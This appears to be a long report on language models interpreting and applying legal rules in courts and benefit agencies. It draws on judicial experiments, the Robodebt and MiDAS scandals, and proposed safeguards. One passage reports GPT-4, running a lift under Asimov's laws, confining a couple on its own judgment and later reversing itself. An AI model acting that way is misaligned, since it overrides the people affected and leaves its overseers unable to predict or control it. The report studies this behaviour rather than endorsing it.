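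This is strong evidence that models can reconstruct what the parties to a contract agreed, but weaker evidence that they can interpret the word "living" in the heating grant. Somebody wrote the clause hidden in the experiment, but the grant's drafters may never have thought about six-week stays. A model that does best on normal arrangements is also weakest when a claimant's circumstances are unusual. Arbel and Hoffman suggest only that the method might extend to statutes, and they want courts to treat predictions as ordinary evidence that the other side can contest.

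### One answer where several are possible

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe how a model can pick one reading of a word that has no single right reading, without the user learning that there were others. They apply the term "ambiguity collapse" both to words with several distinct meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to bodies, feelings or reputations, and to words with unclear boundaries, such as "tall". The second kind of ambiguity is close to open texture.

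Officials and judges also choose one reading over others, and often have to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a language model chooses: it can apply its choice to a huge number of questions, people tend to take its polished answer as final, and that answer usually has no named author and no route of appeal. In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book. The model's reading of the phrase then determined which books pupils could borrow, although no official had chosen that reading.

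Supporters can reply that asking a model the same question 100 times, as Engel and McAdams did, reveals disagreement that a single answer would hide. That works only if the model's answers vary in the way human opinions do. In the second case, Newsom noticed that models sometimes gave slightly different answers to the same question. In a passage quoted by Techdirt, a technology news site, he wrote that this "initially spooked" him but later seemed unremarkable. However, the models in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* varied less than people did. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) warn against replacing human annotators with reasoning models where disagreement matters. The reasoning that makes GPT-5 steadier could therefore make it worse at showing that people disagree about what a word means.

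Waldon and colleagues recommend asking a model for arguments instead of a verdict. A judge could ask for overlooked reasons to read "physically restrained" broadly or narrowly, then check each one against other sources. For a disputed word in a benefit rule, an official could ask for the strongest case on each side and for examples where the two readings lead to different results. This approach depends less on the model's judgment, because the judge or official can reject a bad argument on its merits, but the model may still leave out a good one. Waldon and colleagues also advise using several models and prompts, recording the settings and consulting experts.

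### Two government uses

Governments already use language models to read their own rules. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) compares several attempts to find legal provisions that should be removed. Two of them show that the results depend heavily on the question asked and on how the answer is used.

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration body, wanted to use AI to scan about 200,000 federal rules and mark half for elimination. An employee quoted in the Washington Post said that in a pilot at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, there were "a couple places" where the tool wrongly reported that a regulation went beyond the statute behind it. The employee had checked the wording and found it correct. We can't infer an error rate from one person's account, but this type of mistake is serious because deciding whether a regulation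 stays within a statute is a legal judgment, and acting on a wrong answer could remove a rule that the statute requires.

San Francisco asked an easier question, which was how many reports its laws and resolutions required city departments to write. Nobody knew, and the text ran to 16 million words. Ho and colleagues had built a search tool, STARA, that gives language models each provision together with the definitions and cross-references that affect it. They first tested it on a list of city commissions, and it found all 113 that the city attorney's office already knew of and more than 30 others.

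The work on reports then went through several stages:

1. STARA found 528 reporting requirements.
2. City attorneys set aside about 40 that the city's legislature could not change by ordinance, mostly because they were in the city charter or came from ballot measures. That left 488.
3. Attorneys reviewed each of these and asked the department responsible whether the report still served a purpose. Some that looked obsolete did.
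4. Departments and attorneys drafted a 362-page ordinance. After public hearings, the legislature restored some of the reports.
5. The legislature passed the ordinance by seven votes to four on 14 July 2026. It deleted or consolidated 174 requirements, about a third of the original 528.

The two projects used different tools for different tasks, so the comparison cannot show how much of the better result came from STARA and how much from the review. It does show that mistakes did less harm in San Francisco. If STARA listed a provision that did not require a report, an attorney could strike it off. If it missed one, the city went on writing a report it might not need. The test on commissions shows that STARA could find more requirements than people had, but not how many it missed. Ho and colleagues also built the tool they are reporting on.

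Even with human review, deciding which reports were worth keeping required a value judgement. Critics in San Francisco argued that cutting reports would make the government less transparent. Ho and colleagues reply that many of the reports go unread. The planning department once overstated evictions in a report by about 1,600, or roughly 40%, and the error went unnoticed. That suggests few people were reading the report, but it could also be a reason to check such reports more carefully.

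Several legislators also complained that the ordinance was too large to review, and one relied on AI to understand the changes before voting. Ho and colleagues answer that attorneys and departments had already examined every item, and that repealing requirements one at a time had failed. A 2023 ordinance meant to reduce reporting removed two requirements and added a new one.

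## Letting a language model apply rules to cases

An agency that has settled what a rule means still has to apply it to each person. A language model given this task must use the rule and the facts of a case to decide, for example, whether to pay a heating grant. The decision-maker's freedom depends on how the law is written.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Anyone who knows a car's speed can apply the rule "Do not exceed 55 mph". A standard such as "Drive at a reasonable speed" requires someone to decide what was reasonable on that road in that weather. Drivers know in advance what the rule requires, but it penalises someone doing 58 on a clear, empty road and permits 54 in thick fog. The standard allows the right decision in both cases, though two officials may disagree about either.

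Discretion is the freedom to choose among the results that the law allows. Vague wording in a law leaves room for unforeseen cases. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) note in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that it can also help a law to pass, because each legislator can support the meaning they prefer. But a vague law is harder to interpret and enforce.

Judges sometimes depart from a rule that gives them no discretion, because following it would be unjust. Formalism means deciding by the stated rule alone, even if the result is unfair. Legal realists argue that judges often don't decide this way in practice, even when they write their opinions as if they did.

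### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested how closely judges follow the law by giving 61 US federal judges a fictional car accident case. A passenger is badly hurt while her friend is driving, and the court has valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

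The judges had 50 minutes. They received findings of fact from a fictional colleague who had stepped down, a memorandum from each side, and the full text of every real case and statute that the memoranda cited.

The experimenters varied whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Relying on precedent, the experimenters took that to be the state where both people lived.

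| Court | Accident in | Both live in | Legally correct choice | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 |

Each of these had two versions, one with a more sympathetic passenger and one with a more sympathetic driver. The versions differed in details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer, and whether they had inherited a small house or a large estate.

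Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the same materials as the judges. GPT-5 made the legally correct choice every time, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while the judges had made it 52% of the time. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that do not reason before answering, and they did only slightly worse. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

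With two possible answers, an average of 52% could reflect either guesswork or a consistent pattern. If every judge had applied the law of the place where the accident happened, they would have been right in all the Wyoming cases and wrong in all the South Dakota ones, for an average of about 50%. In their own summary, which Lutzi (2023) published in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*, the researchers report that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard did tend to go by the place of the accident. They also found some bias towards plaintiffs, and decisions were less predictable than they had expected, even under the clear rule.

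Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, as the original researchers did, but they doubt that every departure is a mistake. A judge may read "most significant relationship" as allowing them to weigh more than people's home addresses. Posner and Saran also suggest that judges who bend the law for moral or practical reasons may help it to develop and help the public to accept it. If so, they write, a model's formalism "poses a danger to the rule of law".

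Their experiment gives this argument only limited support. Discretion could explain what the judges did in South Dakota, but Wyoming's rule gives them none. If the judges had been departing from the law to do justice between the parties, one would also expect the sympathetic party to have done better. GPT-5's perfect score does not show how the model would handle a standard that courts have not clearly defined, such as "undue hardship", because precedent had turned South Dakota's standard into something close to a rule.

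#### The war crimes appeal

An earlier experiment offers better evidence that judges respond to something other than the law. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) adapted the appeal of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had supported Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians in Bosnia. The legal question was whether someone who helps an army is guilty of its crimes only if the help was "specifically directed" towards those crimes. Some judges received a precedent that imposed this requirement, which favoured the defendant, and others received one that rejected it.

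The researchers also replaced Perišić with one of two fictional defendants. One was a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and the other was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. The judges gave the precedent little weight and were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. In a later experiment, law students did the opposite.

Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, first circulated in January 2025. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as the students had. According to the 2025 abstract, prompts that urged it to act more like a human judge did not work.

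Posner has since used this resemblance to argue against AI judges. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument works only if experienced judges depart from the law for good reasons. In this case, neither regret nor nationality had any bearing on whether the defendant's help was specifically directed towards crimes, and a claimant has reason to want a decision-maker who ignores such things. The experimenters also changed regret and nationality at the same time, so the results cannot show whether the judges were rewarding remorse or treating a Serb more harshly than a Croat.

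### Law or justice, but not both

A good official often has to weigh a rule against the circumstances of a case. Suppose a claimant misses a deadline by one day because of an operation. Many people would excuse the delay, but fewer would excuse a delay of six months for the same reason.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared how people and language models handle the tension between law and justice. Its six experiments used short written cases and covered about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced law and justice, but the models did not. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their reasoning, while those told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules.

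One sentence in the instructions can therefore decide much of what officials usually decide case by case. A model told to follow the law would probably refuse both late claimants, but it might pay both if told to be just. The person who writes the prompt makes that choice for everyone, perhaps without realising it.

Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents had little effect on their answers, although both affected people's answers. The models became somewhat less rigid when the researchers asked them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves. Even then, they were far more rigid than people.

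Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* summarises related work on contracts, in which people sometimes gave up their rights or shared a loss when the other side was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally right. An agency therefore cannot assume that a model that strictly enforces a rule would still identify an unfair result as unfair.

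All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may be better at balancing. But Posner and Saran's results show no trend in that direction, since the newest reasoning models followed the law most strictly.

### Different models, different decisions

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on every version of the accident case, but that case had an answer in law. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports a study of a question that legal thinkers have disputed for over a century. Suppose a seller has promised goods to one buyer when another offers more. The seller could break the contract, compensate the first buyer in full and still make more money. Some think a contract is simply a choice between performing and paying, while others think that deliberately breaking it wrongs the first buyer in a way that money cannot repair.

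Rizner and a colleague collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models. Every model correctly calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%.

The models still disagreed when told to act as the client's attorney. The instruction made Claude Opus 4.1 24.4 percentage points more likely to advise breaking the contract and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.0 points less likely, while GPT-5 advised it 100% of the time either way. Adding a clause that fixed the compensation in advance made the models more willing to break the contract, by 8.9 points on average. People in earlier experiments had responded the same way.

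The study concerns business advice rather than legal decisions, and Rizner works for a company that makes legal software. But public agencies face the same kind of question. Suppose an agency has overpaid a pensioner by £900 and the law lets it write off the debt "where appropriate". Any good model will calculate the sum correctly. But unless the agency has told the model what counts as appropriate, whether the pensioner has to repay the money could depend on which supplier's model the agency uses.

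### One rule at a time, or all at once

A benefits manual contains hundreds of rules. A programmer can ask a model about each rule separately or give it the whole manual and ask for a single decision. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that the two methods often produce different results.

One study asked six models whether an AI's behaviour in 500 scenarios broke any of 57 rules, simplified from those OpenAI has written for its own models. In one scenario, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

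To measure the problem, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, so a consistent model should satisfy:

verdict on the whole set = highest of the verdicts on the separate rules

The models failed this test in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

Some of that increase could come from chance errors adding up. If a model wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time on each rule, and the errors are independent, checking 57 rules will produce at least one false report in about 44% of innocent cases (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). But chance does not explain why the verdicts shifted mostly in one direction. Between 65% and 79% of the rules, depending on the model, got significantly different verdicts inside the full set, nearly all of them more lenient. Many of the largest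 shifts involved style rules such as "Be warm", but some involved safety rules, including one requiring a model to stay within the scope of action it has agreed with the user.

Leniency can be correct, because courts also read each provision in light of the others, and a claimant who seems to break one rule may be covered by an exception elsewhere. A model that sees one rule at a time will miss that exception. Liao and colleagues object that the models make these adjustments without flagging them, so a condition that lawmakers meant to be absolute can be treated as flexible. If benefit rules work the same way, an agency that pastes the whole manual into the prompt will approve more people than one that asks about each condition in turn.

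Making a model list its verdict on every rule before giving an overall answer reduced the inconsistency in three of the six models but increased it in two. Training worked better. When the researchers rewarded one model, Gemma 4 31B, for giving an overall verdict that matched its separate ones, its inconsistency rate fell from 71% to 38%. The two kinds of verdict then agreed more often, but this does not show which was right. The researchers point out that they could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall one.

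### Rewriting the rules

Changing the rules is another way to make a model's decisions more predictable. A paper by He and colleagues begins with a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When told that a deadly virus had led to a lockdown, the model shut a couple in the lift for their own safety. Later it interpreted "harm" in the same rule differently and let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm.

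Legal systems limit this kind of drift in two ways, and the researchers copied both. Agencies issue regulations to clarify vague statutes, so the researchers repeatedly rewrite any rule that reasonable interpreters read differently. Courts follow shared methods of interpretation, so the researchers also instruct the model to use a particular method, such as keeping to the rule's wording or considering its purpose.

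They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all interpreters agree and highest when they are evenly divided:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here each p is the share of interpreters who give a particular answer. The entropy is 1 if twelve interpreters split six to six, and about 0.41 if they split eleven to one. Both remedies significantly reduced disagreement on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations with chatbots.

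Liao and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, later built an automated version. One program revises the rules while another searches for cases that are still ambiguous, and a penalty discourages revisions that stray from the original intent. The two best sets of rules it produced both stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. Under one set, 18% of the test scenarios became consistent, and under the other, 21% did, while 4% became inconsistent.

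Low entropy shows that the interpreters agree, but they can agree and still be wrong. The rule "Nobody who has spent a night in a care home may have a heating grant" would produce almost no disagreement, but it would be worse than the rule it replaced. Choosing a method of interpretation has the same drawback. A model told to keep to the wording will bar Fuller's memorial truck from the park every time, and one told to consider the purpose will probably admit it every time. Somebody still has to choose between these two consistent methods.

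A software company can also rewrite its own rules whenever it likes, but an agency cannot amend a statute. The agency can publish guidance on unclear words in the statute, but a court may reject it. Liao and colleagues advise people to check every set of rules their program produces.

### Consistency against individual justice

Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions vary much less than people's. This consistency is valuable to claimants, since two people with the same income and illness should not get different answers because one had a more generous official. Discretion also tends to help people who know how to present their case or have someone to do it for them.

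A model that applies rules consistently can repeat a mistake in every similar case. Suppose 1,000 people have the same unusual problem, and a court would rule that they are all entitled to a grant. If officials disagree and approve 60% of the claims, 400 people lose out, but an adviser who sees identical claims decided differently has an obvious ground for complaint. A consistent model may refuse all 1,000, leaving no approved claim to point to, although a successful appeal could put every case right at once.

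Some rules are also tolerable only because officials do not enforce them strictly. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists "perfect enforcement" among the risks of automation. The speeding program that issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit is a small example.

The case for a model is therefore strongest where the law is a rule and the facts are clear. Most people want the income limit for a heating grant to be the same for everyone, and an official who ignores it for one applicant is unfair to the others. The case is weakest where lawmakers have deliberately used a standard, because a model that applies it rigidly turns it into a rule that nobody has approved or even written down. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar division of labour, in which models handle simple, repetitive cases and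 otherwise act as a "sparring partner" for people. In the Chicago lecture, Posner said that when a case could go either way, a human should make the choice "so we can argue about it".

To divide the work like this, an agency needs a way to spot the cases that need a person. A model that follows the law is unlikely to mention hardship in its reasons, so searching those reasons for warning signs will not work well. Katz and Zamir's results suggest another approach, though it would need testing. The agency could put each case to the model twice, asking first what the rule requires and then what would be fair, and send the case to an official whenever the answers differ. The model's inability to combine law and justice would then do less harm, because an official would weigh the two.

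### What to test before a model decides

An agency can borrow the design of the judicial experiments. It writes a realistic case, changes one detail at a time, and decides beforehand whether that detail should affect the result. For the heating grant, the list might begin like this:

| What the agency changes | Should the decision change? |
|---|---|
| Household income last month, from £1,150 to £1,250 | Yes |
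| The claimant's nationality, former job or politeness | No |
| Who pays for the care home, from the council to the claimant | Yes |
| The order of the documents | No |
| One provision or the whole manual | No, unless another provision applies |
| "You are a benefits officer" added to the prompt | No |
| The model | No |
| Severe hardship added to the facts | Only if the law allows officials to consider it |

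A consistent model can still be biased, so agencies need to test carefully whether irrelevant details affect its decisions. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found that models were more consistent than human jurors but showed similar biases, particularly against White defendants and people facing several accusations. An agency that tested only for the prejudices it expected could miss the bias against White defendants.

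The agency should also run each case through the model many times. Posner and Saran cite a test of older models in which some gave inconsistent answers to up to half the questions, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. If a claimant's result changes between runs, the case is either close enough to need an official or too hard for the model.

If a language model makes no errors in 300 representative cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a scheme that handles 100,000 claims a year, that would mean about 1,000 wrong decisions. The test cases should therefore include many of the rare circumstances in which mistakes do the most damage, with separate results for rules and standards. For standards, several experienced officials should decide the same cases independently. If they split seven to three on a type of case, a model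 that gives the majority answer every time does not reproduce their disagreement.

These tests need real files, which an agency cannot simply paste into a public chatbot. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test leading models. A benefits agency could set up something similar and keep test cases there that suppliers never see. It should rerun them whenever the supplier updates the model or anyone edits the prompt, since either change can alter decisions even when the law stays the same.

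## Establishing the facts and events a rule depends on

The experimenters gave the 61 federal judges who decided the fictional car accident case a set of established facts. A benefits office has to decide for itself whether the available records, most of which were made for another purpose, prove what the rule requires.

### Facts under a legal description

A legal rule applies to facts under a particular description, such as "income in the fortnight" or "living together". Records often describe the same events in other terms:

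| Legal condition | What the agency holds | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Income in a given fortnight | Income for the whole tax year | When the person earned it |
| Intent to deceive | Two figures that differ | Who made the mistake, and whether it was deliberate |
| Living together as a couple | Two people registered at one address | Whether they are partners, friends, or landlord and lodger |

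An accurate record does not always prove that a legal condition is met. Someone has to decide what to infer from the record, as South African officials did when they treated any bank deposit as income.

Even interpreting a payslip may require such an inference, because it can cover days in two benefit fortnights. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, in February 2021 an Australian tribunal faulted how the benefits agency had divided income between periods and ordered it to recalculate debts in two cases.

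### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefit. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it evenly across the fortnights of the year.
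3. Compare the result with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the averaged figure is higher, invite the person to show that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to show this, demand repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and spends the other half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Their annual income is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, and dividing by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight.

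| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| True income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income reported to the benefits agency | None required | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The size of the false debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as earnings rise. For example, an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight might fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. If the system wrongly attributed an income of A$1,000 a fortnight to someone who owed nothing, it would calculate that they should have received A$450 less each fortnight (0.5 × 900). Over 13 fortnights, that would produce a debt of A$5,850 (13 × 450).

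Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, and hid it while on benefit, would have the same annual total and really would owe A$5,850. Nobody can use the tax record to tell these two people apart, because no calculation can recover 26 separate amounts from their sum. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits do not have them. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford says this had long been known.

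#### Why it was unlawful

Robodebt was partly a case of a wrongly encoded rule, like those discussed earlier, because the law required the agency to use people's actual fortnightly income. But even a correct encoding would have needed fortnightly figures, which the tax record did not contain.

Deanna Amato's case led the government to concede the point. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) recounts that the agency claimed she owed A$2,754 and sent letters to her old address. When it heard nothing, it added a penalty and seized her tax refund. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the court stated in its November 2019 order that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

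According to the summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia ruling in a class action over the scheme, a debt was invalid if the government relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. The government could therefore still use averaging if, for example, an employer confirmed that the person had worked the same hours all year. Before Robodebt, officials used averaging relatively rarely, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

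The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It did so even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt.

#### What the inquiries found

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found in July 2023 that the scheme was flawed from the outset, often produced inaccurate results, and caused suffering to recipients and their families. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

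The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that two of them, both former senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they prepared the proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

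#### The settlements

The class action first settled in 2021 for A$112 million, on top of refunds. The judge who approved that settlement saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Documents from the Royal Commission later supported the stronger claim that officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent, and two class members sought to reopen the case.

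On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. This includes A$475 million in compensation, from which the company that funded the litigation receives A$35 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered to claim. Those who had repaid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence, or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

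SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The false debts and the two settlements add up to about that much, so the figure probably includes roughly A$1 billion that the government claimed but never collected. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

### Michigan's automated findings of fraud

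Michigan's unemployment agency automated the harder question of whether people had lied. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. In some cases, MiDAS spread an employer's quarterly figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter, as Robodebt did over longer periods.

When the figures differed, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud.

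Fraud required intent, so a mismatch amounted to fraud only if the claimant had lied. The claimant might instead have misunderstood the form, the employer might have entered the wrong dates, or spreading quarterly wages might have created a false mismatch. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so someone with a US$1,000 overpayment could owe US$5,000 before interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

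The agency later reviewed 62,784 findings of fraud from the system's first two years:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, about 70% of the fraud findings were wrong. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review of computer-only findings. A finding counted as wrong if the evidence did not support fraud, though some of the people accused may still have received too much money by mistake. The review cannot show how much human involvement helped, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But 44% of the findings with human involvement were still wrong, which makes it a poor safeguard.

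Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued in 2015. The state argued that they had missed a six-month deadline, counted from when it issued the fraud notices. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the state took their money. In 2022 the court ruled that they could seek damages for violations of their right to due process under the state constitution, and the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement later that year.

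### Machines that read evidence

Robodebt and MiDAS compared numbers. Newer systems also interpret photographs and documents, which creates further ways to get a fact wrong.

In 2023 a Dutch driver, Tim Hansen, received a €380 fine for using a phone at the wheel after a police camera flagged a photograph of him. Hansen said that he had been scratching his head and that the photograph showed no phone in his hand. He had built image-recognition software, and suspected that the training pictures included too few people holding an empty hand to their head. Police procedure requires a person to check each flagged photograph before a fine is sent, so if Hansen was right, both the software and the reviewer mistook an empty hand for one holding a phone.

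In 2025 DOGE, which wanted AI to mark half of all federal rules for elimination, also used a language model to look for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Ho and colleagues cite an investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, which found that the tool often misread the contracts' value. It listed more than a thousand at US$34 million each, though some were worth as little as US$35,000. By June 2025 its output had led to the cancellation of at least two dozen contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments.

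A basic check could have caught this error, because a thousand different contracts are very unlikely to all be worth the same amount. The department could also have compared the tool's figures with its own payment records. Knowing a contract's correct value would not have shown whether the contract was worth keeping.

### Missing data, wrong classifications and disputed facts

These failures have different causes, and a better model would help with some much more than others.

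Robodebt lacked data on what people had earned each fortnight. A more capable model could not have worked this out any better from the same annual total. It might have flagged the total as insufficient and requested payslips, which would have helped if the agency had let it stop there without calculating a debt. Otherwise the remedy is better data, such as payroll reports for each payday.

Hansen's fine and the contract values were classification errors, because the system had the evidence but misread it. Better models can greatly reduce such errors. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 drivers who pass a camera are holding a phone. A system that flags 95% of them, and 1% of everyone else, will produce 95 correct flags and 99 false ones. If a better model cuts the false positive rate to 0.1%, only about 10 flags will be false. On a busy road, that would still lead to many wrongful fines, so drivers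 need a way to see the photograph and contest the fine.

Some facts remain open to dispute until someone has heard from the person concerned. Suppose two people share an address and pay bills from one account, and a benefit rule treats couples differently from single people. They may be partners, or one may have moved in to care for the other after an operation. If 90% of pairs with similar records are couples, a model that gives this pair a 0.9 probability of being a couple is accurate, but its output doesn't show whether they are among the other 10%. They can explain their arrangement if asked. They might also accept every recorded fact but argue that those facts do not amount to living together in the legal sense.

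A language model could make hearings cheaper by asking follow-up questions in ordinary language and organising the replies for an official. But better prediction does not remove the need for a hearing, because a finding that someone meant to deceive the state is an accusation, and a person has a claim to answer even a correct accusation before the state acts on it.

### Four safeguards

#### Notice

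A notice works only if it reaches the person and tells them what they have to answer. An agency that gets no reply should confirm the address and try another way to contact them before it goes further. Doing so might have saved Amato's tax refund. The notice should name the period, the record and the legal condition in question. "Your income does not match our records" is much harder to answer than "Your employer reported A$26,000 for the year. Did you earn any of it between 1 and 14 March?"

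#### A chance to explain

People need enough time to reply, and a way to give an explanation that doesn't fit a form. MiDAS's multiple-choice questions left little room for such explanations. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before the agency refers it for recovery, and generally pausing recovery while a debt is in dispute. It also recommended that departments explain in plain language how their automated decisions work. Without that explanation, someone who receives a false debt may not realise that it came from averaging, and so may not know that the dates on their payslips matter.

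#### The burden of proof

The agency should have to prove the debt or the fraud. As LSJ notes, Robodebt in effect moved this burden to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe the money. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed documents they had no reason to keep.

The argument for putting the burden on recipients is that they know when they worked, and that a guilty person could otherwise escape by ignoring the letters. But failing to reply may be weak evidence of guilt. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people with a mismatch were overpaid. If half of them fail to reply, and so do 40% of the other 700, the silent group will contain 150 people who were overpaid and 280 who were not. The chance that a silent person was overpaid is then 150/430, or about 35%, up from 30% before the agency wrote. An agency that treated silence as proof would be wrong about nearly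 two-thirds of these people.

An agency that gets no reply can ask the employer for payroll records. If the law requires people to answer the agency's letters, it can also penalise them for not answering, without treating their silence as proof of a debt.

Deciding how much proof the agency needs is the same kind of value judgement as choosing a cut-off. An accusation of fraud calls for stronger proof than a request to correct an overpayment, because a false accusation does more harm than a mistaken request.

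#### No adverse finding from a mismatch alone

A mismatch is a reason to ask questions. About 202,000 people in the Robodebt class action received no money from the 2021 settlement. The agency had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information, and the judge thought their claims were weak because the debts did not depend on averaging. So the same data match could lead to a sound debt or a false one, depending on whether anyone obtained the fortnightly figures.

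Designers can build this safeguard into the software by having it store a mismatch as an open question and provide no field for a debt or a finding of fraud until an official has entered evidence for each part of the legal condition. For the person who worked half the year, the official would need evidence of earnings in one of the 13 fortnights on benefit. None exists, so the case would close without a debt.

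## Testing what follows when the target is met

A job scheme has 100 places, and 200 unemployed people want one. They belong to two groups of 100, and the employment office knows what share of each group finds work within a year, with and without the scheme:

| | In work without the scheme | In work with the scheme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Group two | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

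If the target is the number of participants who find work, the office will give every place to group one and report 85 placements instead of 50. But 80 of those 85 people would have found work anyway. Across all 200 people, 105 end up in work if the scheme serves group one (85 + 20), and 130 if it serves group two (80 + 50).

An official document could call either count "total placements". An office that counts only participants could have correct facts about everyone, make accurate predictions and meet its target every year without noticing that 25 more people could have been in work.

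### Goodhart's law
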